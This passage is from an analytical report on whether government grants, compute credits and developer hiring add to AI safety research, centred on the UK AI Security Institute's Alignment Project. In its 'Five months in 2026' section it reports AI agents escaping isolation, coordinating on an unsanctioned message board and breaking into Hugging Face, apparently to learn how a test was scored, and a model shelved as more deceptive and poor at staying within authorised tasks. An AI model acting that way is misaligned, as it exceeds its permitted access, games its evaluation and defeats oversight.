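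The keyword searches covered all generative AI papers, not just those on safety. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones were about safety, so those two rows partly reflect a general interest in medicine and finance. The often-quoted finding that 4% of company papers deal with high-risk subjects also covers all their generative AI papers, and the figure for universities was only slightly higher, at 6%. Google DeepMind produced 63% of the company papers, so the totals are a poor guide to Anthropic or OpenAI, which had just over 60 each.

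Developers may do more safety work than they publish. The collection contained only four papers on moderating and filtering model outputs, yet companies use these safeguards widely. Published research also declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding results for competitive reasons. When a funder finds a gap in the literature, developers may have neglected the subject or kept their work on it secret. If they kept it secret, public research could still help outsiders but would be less likely to change the developer's own models.

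Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on the belief, common among safety researchers, that AI could threaten human survival. So although this belief leads staff to press for safety work, it can also draw attention away from more ordinary harms.

### How many people work on safety?

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a rough estimate of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI had two or three.

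Mentat objects that the estimate leaves "safety" undefined. A count of full-time staff misses engineers who spend one day a week on safety, and a company could raise its total by including its cybersecurity staff. The estimate suggests that safety teams are a small part of these companies, but it is too imprecise to show whether a team has grown by 10%.

Developers do not routinely publish what they spend on safety, how they define it or how much computing power it receives. They disclose even less about next year's safety budget, the posts they plan to fill and the projects they have rejected, which are what an evaluator most needs to know. They also keep most user logs, incident reports and internal test results private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It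 offers a snapshot of several measures, including how Anthropic allocates computing power, and the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor them from inside. A baseline needs figures like these from several companies over several years.

Job advertisements provide some evidence from outside the companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company says a grant allowed it to create a safety post, an evaluator can check whether it had advertised the post before the award. However, advertisements do not show whether anyone was hired, and they miss employees who move between teams.

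Headcount is also becoming a weaker guide to the amount of work done. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, and checking the output takes a lot of staff time. But a safety team could now do far more work without hiring anyone, or hire many people mainly to supervise agents.

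### Five months in 2026

Research grants often run for two or three years, but in 2026 it took less than six months for events to change what developers were likely to do unprompted.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The lawsuit gave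 any company running similar agents a stronger financial reason to control them. In the example, this kind of accident raised safety spending from £100 million to £150 million, but nobody outside the companies knows how much real spending changed.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, which would also have made it a worse product. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The break-in may have led to those requirements, but the timing does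 not prove it.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The group of more than 100 alone equals more than a quarter of the safety staff that Olson had counted at four companies in March, although her definition may not have covered all the same jobs.

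If a government had given Anthropic a safety grant in October, an evaluator comparing the company's behavior before and after would have credited the grant with the delay and all the transfers. The evaluator could not easily have predicted the delay from public documents. In late October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, based on its share prospectus, the company would not slow frontier development on its own. Just over a month later, Anthropic announced the delay without waiting for its rivals.

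Outsiders cannot easily tell how much difference the delay made. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Amodei said that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time. The staff transfers are better evidence of a real change, because they take people away from work that Anthropic expects to be profitable.

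Developers are also beginning to do work that a government might otherwise pay for. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan by early 2027 to set up a safety standards body without government oversight. A government considering funding new industry standards would have to ask what this body was likely to produce without public money.

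AI agents may change the baseline even faster for some kinds of research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that reduced ten measurable faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A two-year grant to reduce a fault this easy to measure could therefore pay for work a developer's agents would soon have done. Deciding which problems deserve attention is harder to automate. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models chose between pairs of safety proposals, and the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

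The baseline can fall as well as rise. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that a senior safety and policy executive was leaving OpenAI in July, after several other employees had moved to Anthropic. Public alarm may fade, and a company that is losing customers may move researchers back to capabilities work. If public funding prevents such a cut, safety spending may look flat even though the funding made a difference.

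### What the law already requires

The law requires developers to do some safety work. As with carbon offsets, only work beyond this legal minimum, called the regulatory surplus, can be additional.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches a year later. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but a company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

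California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law lets each company decide most of what its framework contains.

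| Funded or promised action | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | What could still be additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | Required | Required, and the company must publish it | Stricter limits than the company would have set |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Required | The company must follow its own framework and summarise the results | A new test that other companies can use |
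| Using outside evaluators | Usually required, with exceptions | The company must disclose how far it used them | Deeper or longer access to the model |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required | Required, usually within 15 days | Publishing near misses |

A grant that pays a developer to write a framework California law already requires saves the company money but adds no safety work. A grant for better tests may add some, because a developer can meet a legal duty to test with either careful or careless testing. The offset rules make an exception for laws that nobody enforces, and that exception could apply here too, although enforcing the law would probably cost the public less than paying companies to obey it.

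SB 53 can also strengthen a voluntary promise. If a developer writes a new promise into its framework, rather than only announcing it in a press release, it has to keep that promise or face a civil penalty. It can later change the framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New laws can require safety work that developers now do voluntarily. Amodei has proposed that US federal law require outside testing and give independent evaluators access to AI companies similar to an employee's. If Congress passed such a law, a grant that had arranged this access a year earlier would deserve credit only for that year.

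### One hiring figure and three baselines

Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff when it starts receiving public support and 160 a year later. Before the support began, it had planned to have 150 by then. Similar companies without support increased their safety staff by 70% over the same year.

| Baseline | Staff expected without support | Apparent effect of support |
|---|---|---|
| No change from last year | 100 | +60 |
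| The company's own plan | 150 | +10 |
| Growth at similar companies | 170 | −10 |

The first baseline is the easiest to find but the least credible, as with any simple before-and-after comparison. The second is better if the company wrote its plan before it knew about the support, but companies often miss their hiring targets. If this one usually fills 80% of the new posts it plans, it would have reached 140 without help, and the support would appear to have added 20.

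The third baseline uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change at a supported company with the change at similar companies that received no support. Here the supported company's team grew by 60%, while teams at the other companies grew by an average of 70%. This does not show that the support discouraged hiring, because the other companies may have started with smaller teams, or one may have been recovering from a scandal. With so few frontier developers, the average may come from only two companies. If one grew by 20% and the other by 120%, the estimated effect would be +40 percentage points using only the first for comparison and −60 using only the second.

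Staff who move between developers complicate the count further. If 15 of the 60 recruits came from rivals' safety teams and the rivals did not replace them, the industry gained 45 safety staff rather than 60. Those departures would also have reduced the growth of the rivals' safety teams, making the supported company look better by comparison.

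## Have government safety grants paid for research that would not have happened?

A grant programme that rejects hundreds of applicants has a ready-made comparison group, which the handful of frontier developers lack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched such a programme, the Alignment Project, in 2025. It drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

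Only part of the money is public. The programme opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition that included AISI, Canada's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million. AISI's announcement specifies only one partner's contribution, OpenAI's £5.6 million.

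These sums were large for the field in 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project began with about $20 million. So most of the 60 teams could not have counted on another funder to replace the project's money that year.

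### How AISI chose the projects

Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply, usually for between £50,000 and £1 million. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with an eligible organisation, but AISI could match an independent researcher with a host. Universities and non-profits would typically receive grants covering all their eligible costs. Companies might instead receive investment in return for shares.

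Applicants first sent an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for judging it. None is about what would happen without the grant, but some could still affect how many of the winners needed a grant.

| Criterion | What AISI looked for | Likely effect on additionality |
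|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the programme's aims | Little |
| Feasibility | A realistic plan, budget and timetable | Favours projects that are already well advanced |
| Innovation | More than an incremental improvement on existing work | Favours work that nobody else is doing yet |
| Actionability | Clear outputs, with attention to what industry or regulators need | May favour work that companies would pay for |
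| Team | Expertise and a track record | Favours teams that other funders would also back |

AISI planned to finish this stage within about a week of the deadline, which left little time to investigate what any applicant would have done without a grant. The 101 finalists then spent several weeks improving their proposals with help from AISI researchers, and a separate panel judged the results. The guidance says this panel would use "pre-defined selection criteria" but does not list them. Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria, so one of them may have asked about additionality without saying so publicly.

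The payment terms may have favoured applicants who needed the money least. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, so a grantee has to cover its first salaries itself. AISI's earlier Challenge Fund at first paid only when a project was complete, but the institute switched to monthly payments after hearing from potential applicants, partly to help smaller organisations with cash flow.

### The question Innovate UK asks

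The Alignment Project's application form came closest to covering additionality in its budget section, where applicants had to justify why their organisation needed financial help from the programme. A university group could honestly answer that it had no spare money, even if two other funders were about to offer it some. Applicants also had to declare any co-funding, so an evaluator can see what other money a team had secured, but not what it could have secured if AISI had refused.

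Innovate UK asks more directly whether a project needs public funding in its Growth Catalyst competition for companies with a private investor. Assessors score ten answers from 1 to 10. One of these, headed "Added value", covers what the project would look like without public funding, which other sources of money the company has tried, and why they were unsuitable. Assessors give a 1 or 2 if there is "no reason why the applicant should not fund the work". The agency also contacts the investor to confirm how the grant would affect the proposed investment, and considers the answer in its decision.

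An application can succeed despite a poor answer on added value. If the ten answers carry equal weight, a company that scores 1 for added value and 9 for everything else gets 82 out of 100. Most of the evidence also comes from the applicant. But evaluators can check a written answer later. If a company said it would abandon the project without a grant, then completed it after Innovate UK rejected its application, its answer was wrong.

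AISI had used this kind of test before. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, sought research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to AISI's *Grants*. The journalist Dan Raywood reported that assessors would give priority to innovations that depended on the support. AISI left that condition out of the published criteria for the Alignment Project, which it opened less than five months later.

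### Economists, a non-profit and a start-up

The 60 projects differ so much that a single additionality rate would be a poor guide to any of them. One involves economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape behaviour. They are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying whether a designer could influence an AI system by choosing what it remembers and forgets, which is not an option with people.

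Recipient additionality is probably high for a theory group that is new to AI safety. Established professors already have salaries and many other subjects to work on, so a grant is more likely to change what they and their junior colleagues study than whether they do research at all. Some economists would have turned to AI anyway. An evaluator could check for this by looking for talks, drafts or grant applications on alignment from before July 2025, when the programme opened. If a group had several, the grant probably changed less.

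System additionality is probably high too, though the evidence is less direct. A developer has little commercial reason to pay for abstract theory that may never improve a product. AISI wrote that it deliberately chose research areas it thought the safety community underrated. It was promoting its own programme at the time, but OpenAI has also acknowledged that developers have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research. The main doubt is that AI models are getting better at mathematics, and if developers can soon produce the same theory cheaply, a grant may bring it forward by only a short time.

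A project at Stanford shows how one grant can pay for both neglected and commercially attractive work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. With existing optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and to steer towards safer behaviour. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed the method, so the grant mainly pays to test it at a larger scale. The project will also examine whether a related change speeds up training. Developers would gladly fund that research themselves, but they have less reason to fund the work on steering.

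Grants to non-profits with several donors raise the problem of fungibility, because a grant can free other donors' money for other uses. LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses, and another, trained to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own aims, checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning. Since Scientist AI is LawZero's own project, the grant is more likely to have expanded or sped up the work than to have determined whether it happened.

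A non-profit's donors may be able to cover a study if the government does not. FAR.AI, a safety research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from funders including Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). If a group like this wins £500,000 for a study that it would have paid for from donations, it can spend the donations on its next study. The named study is then deadweight, but the group still does £500,000 more safety research because it has no product launch to fund. An evaluator should therefore judge the grant by the extra study, which may be less valuable than the one in the application.

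Donors may also respond to a government grant by moving their own money. Coefficient Giving, for example, might give £500,000 less to this group and more to another safety group. Safety research as a whole would still grow, but the government would in effect have funded the donor's next choice. The grant would lack system additionality only if the donor kept the money or spent it outside AI safety.

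Start-ups are the hardest to judge from the outside. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* mentioned amounts from $100,000 for a new company up to $1–2 million. A private investor who buys shares expects a profit, and other investors might want the same shares. AISI could then have contributed only an introduction, as when a development bank takes the place of a private lender. If the company sells a tool that makes AI agents more reliable, its rivals will probably offer something similar, so system additionality is probably low too.

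A start-up working on a danger that customers do not yet worry about is a better candidate, for the same reasons as Howell's young energy companies. UK subsidy rules may also help a little by excluding some businesses that regularly win grants, since a business that had received more than £315,000 in small subsidies over three years could be ineligible for an Alignment Project grant.

### Was OpenAI's £5.6 million new money?

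The UK government called OpenAI's contribution "new funding" in its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money was certainly new to the Alignment Project. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million grant would let the programme fund more of the proposals it had already vetted, and that OpenAI would not influence the selection.

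The programme was short of money before OpenAI joined. Geoffrey Irving (2025), then AISI's chief scientist, said in a social media post on 27 November 2025 that his team had found about 100 very promising proposals and needed another £13–17 million. If the 60 funded projects shared the whole £27 million, they received an average of about £450,000 each, so OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of them. Without that money, about 12 projects would probably have missed out in that round unless another donor had answered Irving's appeal.

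But OpenAI might have spent the same money on safety in another way. The effect on the world depends on what it gave up.

| Where the £5.6m came from | OpenAI's total safety spending | Safety research outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money not intended for safety | Up £5.6m | Up £5.6m |
| OpenAI's internal safety budget | No change | Up £5.6m |
| Another outside safety grant that OpenAI then cancelled | No change | No change |

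Even a transfer from the internal budget could do some good, since outside researchers may try ideas that OpenAI's own teams would not, but it would not increase the company's commitment to safety. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI research executive, said the contribution complements the company's internal alignment work, which would be true in all three cases.

OpenAI's budgets from before it began talks with AISI would largely settle the question, provided they showed both its internal safety spending and any money set aside for outside grants. If OpenAI had already reserved £10 million for outside safety research in 2026 without choosing the recipients, the £5.6 million would probably be money it already planned to give. A request to its managers for extra money after Irving's appeal would suggest that the funding was new. An evaluator would also need the company's actual spending at the end of the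 year, to check that it had not cut something else to cover the contribution.

The AI industry supported outside research grants before OpenAI joined the Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI and other developers founded, supports an AI Safety Fund that awarded more than $5 million to a group of 11 grantees (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). If OpenAI gave less to such causes after joining the project, part of its contribution was money it had moved from other funds.

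If the money was new, AISI deserves some credit for attracting it. OpenAI's stated reasons for choosing the institute were its large pool of expert-reviewed proposals and its existing system for making grants. The government had used staff time and grant money to build these, and a company that wanted to fund outside research could use them without reviewing 800 applications itself. This would be a case of crowding in, but only OpenAI's records could confirm it.

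### What happened to the other 41 finalists?

The simplest way for AISI to learn more about additionality would be to find out how many of the 41 finalists it did not fund carried out their projects anyway. If 20 did, a rough estimate would be that 49% of the funded projects would also have happened without a grant. With so few finalists, the true figure could plausibly be from about 34% to 64%.

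An evaluator could also compare the 60 funded teams with the 41 others on a later outcome, such as whether they were still working on alignment two years afterwards. The smallest gap that such a comparison could reliably detect depends on the size of both groups. If about half of all the teams are still in the field, it is:

smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/60 + 1/41)) = 0.28

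The square root, about 10 percentage points, is the typical gap that chance alone would produce between the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a programme with no effect would appear to have an effect one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so an evaluator would detect a real gap of the calculated size four times out of five. That gap is about 28 percentage points, for example if 64% of funded teams stayed in the field compared with 36% of unfunded teams. If the real gap were 15 points, the comparison would miss it about two times in three.

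Using different applicants changes the answer, but every option has a cost.

| Funded teams | Unfunded teams | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | The 41 other finalists | 28 points |
| All 60 | All 740 or so unfunded applicants | 19 points |
| The 15 just above the cut-off | The 15 just below it | 51 points |

Including everyone who applied makes the estimate more precise, but most of those applicants failed at the first stage and are less like the winners. Even with unlimited unfunded applicants, an evaluator could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 18 points, because there are only 60 winners. A regression discontinuity, as in the last row, would compare the most similar teams but could detect only a very large effect. It would also need a single ranking with a clear cut-off, which may not exist if each funder scored proposals differently. Measuring outcomes in more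 detail than yes or no, such as the months of staff time each team spent on alignment before and after the decision, would help to detect smaller effects.

A larger sample would not remove the bias that comes from choosing the better proposals. If 75% of the funded teams were still working on alignment after two years, compared with 45% of the unfunded teams, the gap would be large enough to detect, but part of it would exist because the panel had picked stronger teams. The same bias affects the simpler count of unfunded projects that went ahead anyway. If 49% of the weaker finalists found other money, the winners would probably have done so more often without the grant, so more than 49% of the funded projects would probably have happened anyway.

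How serious this bias is depends on why the 41 did not get grants. If AISI ran out of money, some of them may have been almost as good as the winners. Irving's figures imply that funding all of the roughly 100 promising proposals would have cost about £28–32 million. The programme eventually raised nearly that much, £27 million, yet it funded only 60. Perhaps budgets grew as the finalists developed their plans, or the panel rejected many proposals on quality. Some of the money may also have gone unspent at first. AISI's February announcement described the £27 million as available, while the programme's website later described it as awarded.

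Other factors would bias the estimate in different directions. The unfunded finalists had also received several weeks of expert help with their proposals. If this helped them win money elsewhere, their projects went ahead partly because of AISI, and counting them all as evidence of deadweight would understate what the programme achieved. AISI also allowed rejected applicants to revise their proposals and try again in a later round. Some may have delayed their projects to wait for that round instead of looking for other funders, which would make the grants look more necessary than they were.

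### The round that did not open

In February 2026, both AISI and the UK government said that a second round would open that summer. AISI later said in a notice on *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The change of plan could serve as a natural experiment, in which an outside event removes support for reasons unrelated to the researchers' quality. If the first round brought new people into alignment research, fewer should arrive once the money stops. Suppose the number of newcomers starting projects in AISI's priority areas fell from 40 a year to 25, while in other areas of alignment it fell from 40 to 35. The difference-in-differences estimate of the missing round's effect would be the extra fall of 10 newcomers a year.

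Other changes at about the same time make this difficult. In June 2026, Irving and other members of the AISI team that had run the Alignment Project set up Resolution, a non-profit that works on alignment theory. Their departure may be one reason why AISI did not repeat the programme. Resolution hopes to have 40–80 staff within two years, and it acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other new groups. New university projects could therefore fall because Resolution has hired the researchers, for reasons unrelated to AISI's grants.

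In July, Resolution announced a $160 million philanthropic grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power (Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The funder's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution plans to give a small part of the money to researchers elsewhere. If alignment research held steady after AISI's round failed to open, this grant might be the reason.

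Timing is another difficulty, because the effect of a missing round may not show until first-round projects finish. Many of these can last up to two years, so their results and staff will still appear in the figures for 2026 and 2027.

The Coefficient Giving grant bears on system additionality, even if it spoils the experiment. By Transformer's estimate, it is more than 13 times what the funder spent on all technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the Alignment Project opened. Resolution had a confirmed grant six weeks after its first conversation with the funder. Private donors might have been willing to replace a government grant that would have been hard to replace a year earlier, in 2025, at least for well-known researchers. An economist with no record in AI safety could not expect such a quick answer, so public money may now add most by supporting people whom private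 donors have not heard of.

### What other programmes have measured

AISI's first grant scheme, for systemic safety, funds 20 projects on the risks AI could pose to systems such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) says the scheme will benefit the UK by "catalysing more research in AI Safety". AISI made this claim of additional research before the projects had begun, and did not estimate how much research would have happened anyway.

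Reports from grantees will not show whether the research would have happened without the grant. At the end of an Alignment Project grant, the recipient reports its findings and AISI checks whether it achieved the agreed outcomes. A research team can achieve those outcomes even if it would otherwise have done the same work with other money. The World Bank's ratings of development investments have the same limitation.

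Canada funded four projects as part of the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research). Each receives $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. In one, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta will estimate how often language models fail in ways too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Her research institute, Amii (2026), says her methods come from other fields that deal with rare events and have seldom been used on language models.

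Three of the four Canadian project leaders, including Jiang, already held AI research chairs from CIFAR, which awarded the grants, so they may have had other money to use. This makes it harder to argue that they could not have started without the new grant, although it may well have changed what they worked on. Brooks refers readers to CIFAR's own review of 2025 for the programme's impact. A list of grantees' achievements would be useful, but measuring additionality would also require evidence about comparable researchers who did not get grants.

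The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a much larger programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI, which funds research on mathematical methods for checking that AI systems are safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the teams and their fields but does not estimate what they would have done without the funding. In the United States, the White House called for government funding of similar research a week before the Alignment Project opened. The strongest American evidence on research grants is still Howell's work on energy start-ups, which depended on government records of unsuccessful applicants.

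None of these accounts of safety grants measures how much of the research would have happened without the funding. The funders may have unreleased evaluations, and many of the projects are too recent to have produced much. AISI has the names of more than 700 applicants it did not fund, and the plans and timetables they submitted in September 2025. It could still ask them which projects went ahead, when they began and who paid for them.

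## Do compute credits add safety work or replace planned spending?

The Alignment Project offered its researchers computing power as well as cash. The UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists up to £5 million in credits from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Shared equally among the 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each. AISI now also lists API credits, which pay for queries that researchers' software sends to a company's AI model.

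Compute credits cover charges on a cloud bill, such as the hourly price of renting graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Under AWS's published standard terms, recipients cannot sell credits, transfer them or exchange them for cash. They normally can't spend them on training courses or the upfront fee for a discounted long-term contract. Credits from AWS's research programme expire after a year, and AWS charges any later use to the recipient's card. Alignment Project teams may have different terms, because AWS can also agree to provide credits for a specific project.

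Compute credits vary widely in value. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of API credits for work on AI's risks and effects on society, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Cloud companies' programmes for promising start-ups can be worth hundreds of thousands of euros and last several years, according to a LexBlog summary of a French competition inquiry.

### What a free pound of computing costs the provider

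The list price of a GPU-hour covers the chip, the building, the staff and a profit, and the provider has already paid for most of these. If the chip would otherwise be idle, giving away an hour costs the provider little more than the electricity. Some credits expire unused. If recipients use 80% of a £5 million offer, and each £1 they use costs the provider 40p, the offer costs £1.6 million. But when chips are scarce, the provider may have to turn away a paying customer to supply a free hour, which brings the cost much closer to the face value.

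The provider may also gain customers. AWS describes its credits as "a means to provide an incentive to use our Services". France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, said credits help start-ups avoid large investments but listed them as a risk to competition. Mondaq's *French Competition Authority Publishes Opinion on Cloud Computing* explains that a company that builds its systems around free services may find it hard to leave. A funder that adds £5 million of credits to £15 million of cash and announces £20 million of support is therefore probably overstating what the donors gave up.

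### Where the freed £70,000 goes

A safety team plans to spend £70,000 on compute and then receives £100,000 of credits. It uses the credits first, which frees the £70,000. Its compute rises by at most £30,000, unless it spends some of the freed money on more compute:

extra compute = credits used − planned spending they replace + freed money spent on compute

| What the team does | Extra compute | Extra spending on safety |
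|---|---|---|
| Hires a safety researcher with the £70,000 | £30,000 | £100,000 |
| Buys £70,000 more compute for safety experiments | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Spends the £70,000 on a commercial product | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Does the same, and lets £30,000 of credits expire | £0 | £0 |

As with a cash grant, the records look the same in the first three rows, even if the provider restricts the credits to the safety project. The extra £30,000 of compute may also be worth less than its price. The team had not planned to buy it, perhaps because it was short of money or because the remaining experiments weren't very promising.

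### Public computing schemes

Governments also give researchers time on public supercomputers, in Britain mainly through the AI Research Resource (AIRR). According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the scheme's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the government plans to expand AIRR's capacity at least 20-fold by 2030.

Safety was one reason for building Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, part of the terms of its government grant, lists support for research on reducing frontier risks, "particularly AI safety", but reserves no percentage for it. A workshop slide from STFC (2024), a UK research council, mentions a share for the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, without giving its size. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on the machine.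 Its priority areas included medicine, fusion energy and materials science, but not AI safety.

The US scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024, with computing and other resources from companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the National Science Foundation is now making the scheme permanent (Government Executive, 2026). In *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, Bruch (2026) reports a $35 million award over five years for a new operations centre. She lists AI interpretability, security and trust among the scheme's goals but does not mention any share reserved for them.

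The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The NSF says it enabled work that "may have been difficult or impossible to pursue" otherwise. This is a claim of recipient additionality, which a count of users cannot support. Neither country has published what share of its scheme goes to safety work, so growth in these schemes is also poor evidence that safety researchers have more compute.

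### Bills, expiry dates and queues

Credits leave better records than cash. The provider records how much computing a team uses and when, and earlier bills show what the team paid before it received credits. If a team paid £6,000 a month until its credits arrived and nothing afterwards, the credits replaced its own spending on computing, though the bills don't show what it did with the £6,000 it saved each month.

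Another check is whether a team keeps using as much computing after its credits expire. A team that starts paying for the same amount could probably have paid for some of it all along. If its use falls to almost nothing, the credits were probably necessary, although the project may simply have finished. But an expiry date can lead researchers to run low-value experiments in the final weeks rather than lose unused credits. On Isambard-AI, usage quotas over the life of each project may limit this rush.

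When demand for compute credits exceeds supply, applicants who don't receive them provide a comparison group. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that this government fund received over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even running all its chips nonstop. These figures reflect demand for free computing and don't measure how much the applicants would have bought.

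Some funders ask applicants about additionality directly. In *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), the UK government sought evidence that an applicant's progress was "limited by scale of compute, not expertise". In July 2026, its *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in cloud credits. Officials planned to score additionality alongside national benefit, impact and deliverability, and to survey both successful and unsuccessful applicants. But if demand far exceeded supply, they would filter applications on national benefit and deliverability alone and then hold a ballot, so additionality would not affect selection when places were scarcest.

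### Old projects under new names

Metering the use of credits cannot show whether a project is new. AWS excludes "ongoing or established research projects" from its research credits, which is a crude test of whether the credits support additional work. A team can pass it by delaying the project's start, as companies can under the EU's aid rules, or by giving the next stage of an old project a new title. Dated code, earlier grant applications and past cloud bills would help an evaluator detect these tactics.

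A compute meter does not record the purpose of a calculation. A team might use 7,000 GPU-hours to train a more capable model and 3,000 to test whether the model deceives people, then report all 10,000 as safety research. Sometimes the training is necessary for the test. To judge how much of the work was about safety, a funder would need a list of the experiments planned before the award and logs of what the team ran.

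The effect also depends on what AWS would have given anyway. It was already giving researchers credits, which it says come out of each year's budget. If the £5 million came from the same budget, safety researchers may have gained at the expense of scientists in other fields. If AWS would have given those safety researchers credits anyway, the Alignment Project changed only the name of the programme that supplied them. That is less likely for students, who can request at most $5,000 under AWS's ordinary research scheme.

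### Compute and published research

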